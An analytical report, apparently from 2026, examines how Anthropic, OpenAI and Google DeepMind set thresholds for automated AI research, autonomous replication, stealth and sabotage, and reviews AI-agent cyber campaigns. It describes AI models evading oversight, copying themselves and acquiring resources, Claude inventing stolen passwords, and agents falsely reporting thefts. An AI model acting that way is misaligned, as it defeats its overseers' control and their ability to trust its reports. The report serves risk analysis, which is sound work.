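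A change in computing prices can also change whether the same model meets the threshold. If computing becomes half as expensive, the 60 copies per researcher cost $3 billion, which is within Anthropic's limit. This makes sense, since a company is more likely to hand over its research when it can afford to. But the factor of five is somewhat arbitrary. A company in a close race might pay ten times its payroll to have the work done sooner, and neither cost limit allows for that.

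An entire research staff also includes the people who choose which projects to pursue, and ten thousand copies of a model that is bad at this cannot replace them.

### Doubling the rate of progress

In Anthropic's example of its doubling, a company in a normal year trains with three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, for an effective gain of 3 × 3, or 9×. Doubling the rate of progress fits two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, the result is 9 × 9, or 81×, rather than 18×.

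If a company's yearly gain is 9×, working *k* times as fast would raise it to 9^k. With OpenAI's fivefold speed-up, the same 9× would become 9^5, or about 59,000× in a year.

The doubling is also harder to reach if AI improves only the algorithms. Computing power would still grow threefold in a year, so the algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 27 = 81), which ordinarily takes three years.

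Doubling researchers' output need not double progress either, as Anthropic points out. Research also needs computing power for experiments, and a team that has twice as many ideas may simply wait in a longer queue to test them. A common simplification is

pace of progress = L^a × C^(1 − a),

where *L* is the amount of research work, *C* is the computing power available for experiments, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the pace depends on the work. Both *L* and *C* start at 1. If *a* is 0.5, doubling the research work raises the pace by only 41%, and it takes four times as much work to double it. Extra copies of a model may do even less than this, because they use computing power that the experiments could have used.

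A threshold based on the number of AI copies or lines of code could therefore badly overstate the danger. The pace of progress is a better measure because it already reflects any bottlenecks.

OpenAI measures the pace of progress in calendar time. Its example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, and a fifth of the time would mean about four weeks. The pace must last for several months, which reduces the risk of a false alarm from one lucky project but also delays the finding that the threshold has been met. The post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* estimates that about three years of progress could accumulate before OpenAI reached Critical by this route. That is about right if "several" means seven, since seven months at five times the normal speed would produce 35 months of progress. If it means three, the figure is 15 months.

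The same post criticizes OpenAI for defining neither a generation of improvement nor "several months", and says that nobody has a way to compare one release with the next. It proposes that OpenAI halt when its models can succeed half the time at tasks that take a person two months, as measured by an independent body. This threshold would be easier to check, but it would again measure how difficult a task one agent can finish. A company could speed up its research a great deal without reaching it, by running thousands of agents that can't complete two-month tasks.

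### From one junior researcher to the whole staff

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it into two levels in version 2.1 of its policy, in March 2025. A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research work, and the upper level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and efficiency. Anthropic kept both levels in version 2.2.

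The lower level compared a model with one junior employee. A model that could replace one could presumably replace many, since the company would only have to run more copies. But the level didn't require anyone to estimate how many copies the company could afford or whether they would speed up research. By version 3.1, in April 2026, the comparison was with the entire research staff.

That change added quantity to the wording and made the threshold harder to reach. A model that can do everything a new graduate does would have reached the old lower level. It does not meet the current substitution test, however many copies Anthropic runs, because the staff it would have to replace includes senior scientists. A company running ten thousand copies might still meet the acceleration test, but only if the pace of progress doubles.

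The acceleration test has needed the most correction. The April revision clarified what had to double, but it left another problem because Anthropic compared the actual pace only with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI.

Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some index. The easy ideas then run out, and its researchers would now achieve only 5 points a year without AI, but with AI they still achieve 10. The company could have met the April condition for speed because it is progressing twice as fast as it would without AI, even though it is progressing no faster than before.

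Anthropic decided in July that this should not count. Progress now also has to be twice as fast as the fastest pace the company has observed over at least three generations of models without significant contributions from AI. In the example, that means 20 points a year. Anthropic also now asks whether continuing the trend "seems likely" to lead to greater acceleration, where it used to ask whether it "could". The company says the threshold is meant to capture the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

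The July wording suits that purpose better, but a company can rely heavily on AI without reaching the acceleration threshold. The invented company is below it, even though it depends on AI for half of its progress and may have handed over much of its research.

### What Anthropic measured in 2026

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field was very low. Its evidence included research tests, monitoring for acceleration and a staff survey. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

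In August Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed an acceleration of "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to a private version of the report and, according to Zinner, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Evidence of this kind is much too imprecise to distinguish 1.97 from 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it had not.

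METR also spent 11 weeks investigating the pace of research at Anthropic, with access to staff and to data on unreleased models, and published the results on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

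Some of the other estimates come from the system cards for two smaller releases, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the Opus figure in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

| Estimate | Speed-up | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August Risk Report | Less than 2× | Not public |
| METR's calculation from the private version | 1.97× | Not public |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5× | None given |
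| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7× | None given |
| METR, from the benchmark index | 1.9× | 1.5× to 2.8× |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2× | 1.3× to 3× |

METR's index figure is higher than the one in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. An outsider who looked only at public models would have missed some of the acceleration.

Applied to Anthropic's example, 1.9 times the normal rate turns a yearly gain of 9× into about 65×. The ends of the range give 27× and 470×. The central estimate is close to the 81× that twice the normal rate would give, but the range is so wide that a measurement of this quality could not show that a company had passed exactly 2.

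The threshold also depends on what caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted. METR's best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. If so, AI alone would have raised the pace by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That would be enough under Anthropic's wording, which requires only that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation.

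The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the 1.9× falls to about 1.6× under the July wording. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public has to rely on METR's judgment. METR does not accept payment from AI companies for its work, although Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that the companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

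The staff's own estimates were far higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that people who used the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and an individual's gain differs from the whole company's. Still, a twelvefold gain in output is consistent with a 1.9-fold gain in pace if *a* in the earlier formula is about 0.26, which would mean that doubling the pace takes about 14 times as much research work.

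Anthropic also counts how much of the work its models do. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Claude could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt in 26% of the company's measured AI research work by August, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents were working at once on its most-used internal platform. But Claude had not reached full autonomy in any measured area. Most of the acceleration comes from AI that assists people, so Anthropic can be close to a doubling in speed while still a long way from replacing its staff.

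### A determination based on forecasts

In a stock-market filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward. In another on 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said that it had met the threshold. Zinner notes that Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff, so the determination relies on the acceleration test and on forecasts.

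The words "observe or expect" in the acceleration test made this possible. They are useful because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for a clear doubling will act late. But Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

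I would trust a determination like this more when it goes against the company's interests, as this one does.

OpenAI has made no comparable announcement. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra names the Critical level for cybersecurity and does not mention self-improvement. In September the company wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That statement is relevant to the Critical level, but a model could have the impact of an assistant for every researcher without being autonomous, and research could in principle become five times as fast while people still direct it. The post about OpenAI's red line adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had tested.

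Doubling the speed of progress, as in Anthropic's threshold, would still fall far short of Critical at OpenAI. A model generation that took 20 weeks in 2024 would take ten, but the threshold requires four. Google does not quantify "substantially", so we cannot tell whether a doubling would count there.

### Counting attackers the same way

AI companies can count teams, costs and speed in thresholds for automated AI research because they are measuring themselves. Anthropic knows its payroll, can ask its researchers how they work and sees the scores of new models before anyone else. Companies don't know how many attackers there are, what they spend or how they would have done without the company's model. Even with its advantages, Anthropic needed a long investigation to reach an estimate of "about twice, or perhaps 1.3 or 3 times".

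The substitution test would carry over fairly well to cyberattacks. A threshold could be set at the point where a model can do the work of an entire ransomware gang at no more than some multiple of the gang's costs. A company could test this by hiring professional security testers, giving them and the model the same defended practice networks for a month, and comparing the cost per successful intrusion. This would supply the throughput figure missing from OpenAI's evidence on cyberattacks.

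The cost limit would have to be different, though. Suppose a gang spends $1 million a year on its members and takes in $3 million. A model that does the same work for $4 million is within a factor of five of the members' cost, but the gang would lose money by using it. For criminals, the natural limit is what the crime earns. Even that limit would miss some attackers, because states may not care about profit and some attackers will run models on stolen accounts and pay nothing.

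OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement could also be adapted to cyberattacks. The adapted threshold might be a model whose impact equals giving every existing attacker a mid-career hacker as an assistant. This would clearly cover people who still direct their own attacks, whereas the two kinds of automation that OpenAI names in its cyber threshold may not.

The acceleration test is the hardest to transfer. A company could watch for a doubling in the growth of losses from cyberattacks that is plausibly tied to AI. But many victims don't report attacks, and attackers use models from several developers, so no developer has complete data. More fundamentally, faster research gives some warning because it is not itself a catastrophe, whereas a doubling in successful attacks means the harm has already happened. A company would therefore have to rely on the "expect" half of Anthropic's phrase,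 and outsiders would again have to trust forecasts they can't see.

### Harm that leaves research no faster

None of the research thresholds covers mass use outside research. If criminals ran a million copies of a model to file false insurance claims, they would not speed up AI progress or make any researcher easier to replace. The same is true of mass phishing or propaganda.

Large numbers of agents inside an AI company can also be dangerous without speeding up progress. Thirty thousand agents that keep progress at its usual pace have as many opportunities to damage the company's systems as thirty thousand that double it. Anthropic covers that danger in a separate threshold for misaligned systems.

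A measure of overall progress can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill. Suppose cyber tasks make up a tenth of an index, and a company's agents make cyber skills improve five times as fast while everything else improves at the normal rate. The index would rise only 1.4 times as fast as before, well short of a doubling.

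## Autonomy thresholds and the question of persistence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all once had thresholds for models that could keep themselves running. Such a model would find money and computers without human help and use them to run more copies of itself. These thresholds came closer to addressing persistence and parallelism than anything in the weapons or cyber thresholds. Between October 2024 and April 2025, each company removed or downgraded its threshold. The remaining provisions in this area mostly concern misaligned systems that could undermine the people in charge of them.

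### The end of the replication thresholds

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. A model that reached it would have needed the ASL-3 standard, a package of stronger protections against misuse and theft. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint. If a model reached it, Anthropic would evaluate the model further and prepare stronger safeguards sooner, but would not have to apply them.

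Anthropic explains in its changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. It had since decided that these capabilities, "at the levels we initially considered", did not require ASL-3. That leaves open whether higher levels would, but the current policy has no replication threshold.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had an autonomy level for a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run and sustain additional copies on rented hardware. Version 2.0 dropped this level in February 2025 and introduced levels for models that might deceive their overseers. The version history in Google's current framework gives only dates for the early versions, so it does not explain the change. The old concern is still partly reflected in a remark that protecting the weights also guards against a model "exfiltrating itself", or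 copying its own weights out of the company.

OpenAI's December 2023 framework covered autonomy in one category, Model Autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI split it into three. AI self-improvement became a Tracked Category, with High and Critical thresholds. Long-range Autonomy became a Research Category, as did Autonomous Replication and Adaptation. Research Categories have no thresholds.

### OpenAI's two Research Categories

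Long-range Autonomy is a model's ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough to cause the kind of harm behind a High threshold, such as a cyberattack. The ARA category covers a model that can survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources to "maintain and scale its own operations". The model must also be able to commit crimes that together cause severe harm, whether or not someone tells it to, without using capabilities from the Tracked Categories.

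A model with Long-range Autonomy can finish one large task. Autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) describes a model that, like a business, has to cover its costs, replace what it loses and grow.

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group periodically reviews the results and can recommend changes. But the category has no High or Critical level, so it alone never requires OpenAI to make a determination, hold back a release or halt development.

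OpenAI lists a "potential response" for each category. If a model with Long-range Autonomy is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI would require a report on safeguards against misalignment. For autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), the potential response is to make it a Tracked Category. Taken literally, this means that if OpenAI found that a model could survive and replicate without help, its next step would be to start writing a threshold. OpenAI would surely do more in practice, but the framework doesn't specify what.

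OpenAI keeps both categories below tracked status because it considers their threat models not yet mature enough. It says it could track them later, once they meet its five criteria. The rewrite that Constantin reported in August would be an obvious occasion to reconsider.

### When copies can replace themselves

The ARA category passes the quantity test more clearly than any of OpenAI's misuse thresholds. "Survive" refers to persistence and "replicate" to parallelism, and the crimes have to cause severe harm "collectively", so many small ones can add up. In the earlier fraud example, a hundred copies caused a loss of $7.3 billion. Under the ARA wording, an evaluator would also count the thefts and extortion committed by all the other copies, for as long as the copies kept running.

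The exclusion of tracked capabilities may partly undo this. Suppose the copies earn their money from phishing and simple ransomware. OpenAI has separated such "conventional cyber abuse" from the operations its cyber threshold is meant to cover. Yet a strict reader could say that phishing uses a cyber capability, which would exclude it from ARA. The harm could then fall outside both categories.

The importance of extra copies depends on whether they can replace themselves. Suppose each copy eventually runs out of money or gets shut down. Before that happens, it starts two new copies with probability *s*, and otherwise starts none. On average, it leaves 2*s* successors.

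If *s* is 0.4, the average copy leaves 0.8 successors, and any population dies out in the end. A thousand copies shrink to about 107 after ten generations. If *s* is 0.6, the average is 1.2, and the population can grow without limit. A single copy may still be unlucky. Its line dies out if it leaves no successors, or if it leaves two and both of their lines die out, so the probability *e* of dying out satisfies

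e = (1 − s) + s × e².

For *s* = 0.6, the relevant solution is e = (1 − s)/s, or about 67%. If there are ten copies at the start, the chance that all ten lines die out is 0.67^10, or about 2%.

An improvement in *s* from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore matters more in the long run than starting with a hundred times as many copies. The tipping point at *s* = 0.5 is a reason to treat replication as a capability and test for it. Below that point, the number of starting copies still affects the damage. If a thousand copies started with *s* at 0.4, there would be about 5,000 copies in total, including the original thousand, before the last one stopped, and all of them could commit crimes in the meantime.

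The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. But a hosting company that learned to recognize one copy could shut down many at once, so a large population might die out sooner than the formula predicts.

### Google's stealth level

Google's framework now has a Tracked Capability Level for stealth and situational awareness. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to discover and use relevant details of the model's deployment. A model reaches this level if its reasoning gives it enough of both that, without additional mitigations, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

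After that, Google periodically assesses the risk from misalignment, including from sensitive internal uses such as automating AI research. It adds safeguards if the risk would otherwise be unacceptable. It can also accept the risk because the model, though able to cause the harm, is very unlikely to be inclined to. Google requires a safety case for a Critical Capability Level, but not at this level.

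This level is quite different from the one Google DeepMind dropped. A model could be good at avoiding oversight inside Google but unable to earn enough to rent a computer, and another might run a profitable online business for years without trying to hide.

More copies would not normally change whether a model reaches the stealth level, because the sentence attributes the danger to the model's reasoning. But the number of copies could matter under the words "cannot rule out". Suppose each of 30,000 copies has an independent one in 100,000 chance of seriously undermining human control during a year. An evaluator who considered one copy would call the risk negligible, but the chance that at least one copy does so is about 26%. That combined risk counts only if "the model" is read as all of its copies.

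### Anthropic's threshold of use

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers AI systems that are "highly relied on," have extensive access to sensitive assets, and have a "moderate capacity" for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems could carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems that AI companies use extensively themselves, because such systems could influence how a company trains their successors and what evidence it uses to judge their safety.

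In May 2025, Anthropic still treated internal sabotage by AI as part of the threat that one of its research thresholds was meant to address. The research threshold is now so demanding that a separate threshold for sabotage makes sense, because a company can depend heavily on AI long before AI can replace its researchers.

A system can cross this threshold through wider use alone. A company might give a model to 50 employees in January to summarize meetings. By June, 5,000 copies might write most of the company's code, run its safety tests and hold the passwords to its training computers. The model's weights and skill would be the same, but it might now have a plausible way to sabotage something important, which it didn't have in January.

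The wording therefore passes the quantity test, but only for copies that add to reliance or access. One more copy with the authority to approve changes to the training code could add much more than ten thousand that summarize meetings. Anthropic gives no figure for high reliance, so outsiders can't tell whether 3,000 internal agents would be enough or whether it would take the 30,000 that Anthropic was running this summer.

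"Moderate" is also an unusually low bar for skill. A system doesn't have to match an expert, so a mediocre but trusted one can meet the threshold. The bar for harm, however, is very high. A million copies that each cost a customer a few hundred dollars would not meet the threshold, because those losses don't make a global catastrophe more likely. The system also doesn't have to operate for long, since a single act of sabotage could be enough.

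### The loss-of-control tiers OpenAI wrote for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for regulators, also still covers replication. In it, OpenAI defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The definition also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. OpenAI sets out three tiers, which it calls exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

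At the second tier, a model has roughly the impact of an expert human carrying out "complex, sustained tasks" and can reliably evade detection. At the third, it is better than the most expert humans at most complex projects and can operate autonomously for long periods. One example is a model that can acquire resources and expand its capacity while others try to stop it.

This is the most explicit reference to persistence in any of the companies' current documents, but it applies only to models that surpass the best experts. A model with the skill of an ordinary office worker could run for two years, pay its own bills and start a thousand copies of itself without reaching the third tier.

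The table separates a long task that a model completes once from continued operation by many copies.

| Threshold or category | Status | Is one long task enough? | Does it require continued operation? | Can more copies change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, autonomy (2024) | Dropped | No | Yes, the model has to sustain its copies | Copies are the result the level describes |
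| OpenAI, Long-range Autonomy | Research Category | Yes | Only until the task is done | If they can share the task |
| OpenAI, ARA | Research Category | No | Yes | Yes, because harms add up |
| Google, stealth and situational awareness | In force | The ability is enough | No | Barely |
| Anthropic, misaligned systems | In force | One act of sabotage is enough, if plausible | No | Yes, if they add reliance or access |
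| OpenAI, loss of control, third tier | Exploratory | No | Yes | Not below expert skill |

### How long agents worked in 2026

Some of the best public evidence about unattended work comes from OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra. In the browser test described earlier, Astra started with a goal, the target's source code and some standard research tools. It worked for 29 hours, then another 12 after the experts asked it to adapt its attack to the official release.

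Under the definition of persistence used here, those are two separate runs, because a person gave the model a new instruction in between. The 29 hours also understate the amount of work, because Astra had 64 subagents available. If all of them had been busy throughout, they would have done 1,856 hours of work, roughly what a full-time employee does in a year, though the true figure is probably much lower.

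In late September OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. OpenAI gives them the same capability levels as the underlying model, High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity, and refers readers to Astra's existing evaluations. This is close to a real-life quantity test. The model's skill stayed the same, it could now operate for much longer, and the verdict did not change. (In cybersecurity it could not have risen anyway, since Critical is the highest level.)

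OpenAI did test how persistence affects the agents' behavior. In one evaluation, a dot received an initial task, five or ten related tasks and then a final one, all in the same environment. Its permissions often changed between tasks, and it had to infer them from context. Moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of the samples with five related tasks and 19.7% of those with ten. OpenAI saw no severe violations.

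If the risk were the same for every task, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise the rate from 8.6% to about 14%. The actual increase was larger, which suggests that mistakes become more likely as a chain gets longer, although chance could account for some of it. The result for twelve tasks improved when OpenAI set an explicit reasoning budget.

Extra time alone seemed to matter less. OpenAI gave Astra a simulated clock, a way to wait and a time budget of between four minutes and one year. Astra failed a test of whether it would respect a warning against an action 17.2% of the time with four minutes and 15.0% with a year. But OpenAI cautions that the one-year setting was far from anything in its training, and that Astra spent less simulated time on the tasks in that setting. Because Astra spent most of the simulated year waiting, the result is weak evidence of how it would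 behave over a year of work.

### What a time horizon leaves out

Researchers often summarize an agent's endurance as a time horizon. In METR's popular version, this is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Astra's 29 hours measure how long the model took, and OpenAI did not report how long a human expert would have needed, so the figure is not a time horizon.

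If a model is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is

0.5^(t/h),

where *h* is its time horizon. A model with a horizon of 16 hours completes an eight-hour task about 71% of the time, but a 160-hour task only 0.1% of the time. An evaluator might conclude that month-long projects are far beyond it.

That conclusion holds if the model has to do the whole project in one attempt. Suppose instead that the project splits into ten parts of 16 hours each, and that someone or something can reliably check each part. The model succeeds at each part half the time, so it needs two attempts per part on average, or twenty in total. With about twice the work, the project almost always succeeds instead of almost always failing. Many copies could also work on different parts at the same time if the parts don't depend on one another.

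A long horizon is therefore good evidence that a model can carry out a long task once, which is what Long-range Autonomy requires. It is much weaker evidence that the model can keep operating. A model might complete two-month projects but stop after each one until a person assigns the next. Conversely, a simple program that sends the same fraudulent email every minute can run for years, although each email would take a person only seconds. To measure the persistence in the ARA category, an evaluator would have to test whether an agent chooses its next task, recovers from interruptions and earns more than it spends.

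### Whether the companies were right to demote replication

The companies had sensible reasons to move away from replication thresholds. Anthropic's first one was a placeholder, and a company that ties expensive safeguards to a placeholder may end up protecting against the wrong thing. OpenAI made a similar point about immature threat models. If nobody can describe how self-copying leads to thousands of deaths, it is hard to set a threshold for it.

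Replication also does little damage by itself. Ten thousand copies of a harmless model are still harmless, apart from the cost of computing. Someone has to pay that cost, and if a copy costs $40 a day to run and earns $30, it cannot sustain itself. On this view, the danger lies in what the copies can do, and the weapons and cyber thresholds already cover the most dangerous of those capabilities.

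OpenAI deals with autonomous models partly through its cyber category. Alongside the High threshold, it warns that a model with both cyber skills and Long-range Autonomy could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". When OpenAI designated Astra as Critical, it named unauthorized actions by the model itself as one of two ways severe cyber harm could occur, and required safeguards against such actions during development as well as after release.

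However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's potential response to Long-range Autonomy would extend these safeguards to models rated High in biology or self-improvement, but only if OpenAI decides that the model is capable of long-range autonomy, and it has set no threshold for that. A model that is poor at hacking but good at working unattended could avoid these safeguards.

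The blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects more generally that a company should track risks "long before they become problems". It makes this point about persuasion, which OpenAI removed from the framework in the same revision, but it applies at least as well to replication. Threat models mature when people test for the capability and study the results. OpenAI has promised to do that research, so the remaining disagreement is about whether it should commit in advance to how it will respond to the results.

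The claim that replication needs other dangerous capabilities to cause severe harm is also open to doubt. Fraud, theft and extortion require no exceptional skill in biology or hacking, and OpenAI itself, in defining ARA, assumes that a model could cause severe harm without any tracked capability. In the document for regulators, OpenAI treats loss of control as a separate risk category and sets a much lower bar for harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. That document goes further on this subject than OpenAI's voluntary framework, which the company says sometimes exceeds legal requirements.

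Demoting ARA was easier to defend in 2024 and early 2025, when agents could rarely work unattended for a full day, than it is now that OpenAI sells always-on agents. A tracked ARA threshold would probably change little for Astra, which is already subject to the safeguards for Critical models. It would matter more for a cheaper model that is below High in every Tracked Category but can find paid work, cover its own costs and keep running for months.

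## Attacks of 2025 and 2026 that relied on volume

Attackers have used AI agents in real campaigns since at least the summer of 2025. Anthropic investigated two of the best-documented campaigns that year, and a much larger wave followed in autumn 2026. Most of these attackers used familiar methods against more targets than they could have handled without the agents.

### One extortionist and seventeen organizations

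In its August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who stole organizations' data and threatened to publish it unless they paid. This one operator used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and may have affected at least 17 organizations within a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000, and a few were higher. Anthropic does not say whether anyone paid.

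Claude helped at every stage, from finding victims to working out how much each could afford. Anthropic didn't quantify how much of the work Claude did, and its descriptions differ. According to OODAloop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*, Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". In November, though, Anthropic wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both descriptions could be accurate if Claude did much of the work at each stage while the operator decided what to do next.

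The operator had given Claude a file of preferred methods, so they probably had some experience. Klein argued that one sophisticated person could now do what used to take a team of such people, which is mainly a gain in quantity.

Anthropic's RSP has never had a cyber threshold, so Claude had not reached one. Anthropic does not say which model the extortionist used, and its precautions for Claude Opus 4 concerned weapons.

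OpenAI's abandoned Medium level would have fit this case well, since it covered models that make human attackers more productive. The High threshold might also fit, but OpenAI treats opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse, and this extortionist also picked victims opportunistically.

The sums were small by the frameworks' standards. If all 17 organizations had paid $1 million, the total would have been $17 million. At that rate, a thousand such operators working for a year would take in about $204 billion, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's framework, but this would require 204,000 victims to pay $1 million each.

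### Thirty targets for a state-linked group

The second campaign was discovered in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The paper does not give the number of people who ran the campaign or the monetary value of the stolen data.

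Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from investigating a network to breaking into it. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. Several copies of Claude worked on different targets at the same time, and the system kept track of its progress over several days.

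If people do only 10 to 20% of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations. But Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by reporting stolen passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check everything. If checking raises the human share from 10% to 20%, the gain falls from tenfold to fivefold.

The group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source security tools. Most of what it built itself was software that connected these tools to Claude and divided the campaign into small tasks. Anthropic concluded that cyber capability increasingly comes from coordinating common tools rather than from technical innovation. A test of whether the model could invent a new kind of attack would not have measured most of what made this campaign possible.

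The 80 to 90% figure is uncertain because Anthropic inferred it from the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude, and could not see work the group did with other tools or by hand. The figure also does not reflect the difficulty of each task. Choosing the right target, for example, may take little time but matter a great deal. The report names no victims and includes no technical traces that other investigators could compare with their own records.

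General skepticism about AI companies' cyber warnings has continued. In 2026, according to The Record, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and other researchers cautioned that early claims about Anthropic's Mythos risked overstating the immediate threat, and noted that earlier AI-enabled tools had prompted similar warnings. Their criticism concerns a later model, but it is a good reason to want outside confirmation of this campaign too.

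The human approvals make it debatable whether Claude automated whole operations under OpenAI's wording, but Claude clearly let the group attack more targets at once. Whether the campaign met Google's threshold would depend on how much harm the intrusions did and how many similar campaigns Google expected.

### The attack tools of autumn 2026

Other attackers soon ran campaigns on a similar scale. Check Point Research reported that one Russian-speaking actor with commercial AI tools had misused logins on 600 devices in 55 countries in under six weeks in early 2026. IT Voice describes another case, in which a single operator targeted nine Mexican government agencies and AI executed more than 5,000 commands.

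The attacks that followed in the autumn relied heavily on free software. On 26 July 2026, a developer published ARTEX, a program that connects a language model to security tools and divides the work among several AI agents. It was meant for authorized security tests, but attackers were using it within weeks. When the developer withdrew the code in October, there were more than 12,000 copies, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

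Government agencies in Britain and the United States described the change similarly. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC said that neither the flaws nor the tools were new, but attackers could now work faster and more persistently at low cost.

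CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued its own alert on 30 November. MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* quotes it as saying that the tools let attackers target more organizations but do not change their methods or the vulnerabilities they exploit. CISA said it had responded to "numerous incidents" but did not say how many. On 5 December, the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October in which people played a limited part, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*.

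The best figures come from individual campaigns. Check Point found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had accidentally exposed their databases, so its researchers could read the attackers' instructions and the agents' work. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarizes two of the campaigns Check Point found. Microsoft and CrowdStrike, another security company, documented the other two in the table.

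| Campaign | Scale | What people did | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of certificates for signing iPhone apps | 10 services over about two weeks | Checked progress and adjusted priorities | More than 300 certificates, of which three passed every check |
| Cryptocurrency theft | 292 objectives and 400,791 agent messages | Set the initial goals | No money |
| Intrusions by VAPOR PANDA, a China-linked group | More than 200 organizations in 11 days | Steered the agents at key decisions | Further activity confirmed inside nine organizations |
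| Login attempts on Microsoft accounts | 327 accounts and more than 111,000 attempts in a day | Not reported | No successful logins seen |

The certificate theft is the clearest example of quantity making up for a low success rate. Only about 1% of the certificates passed every check, but the AI models cost an estimated $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate, not counting the operator's time or other equipment. The campaign also combined all three parts of quantity, since two installations worked in parallel for two weeks on many small tasks.

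In the cryptocurrency campaign, the agents found serious flaws, but the attacker earned nothing. Some agents reported successful thefts because a system had returned the word "success", even though the attacker's wallet was still empty. An agent that can't tell whether a theft worked can't learn much from its failures, so running it for longer may only produce more false reports.

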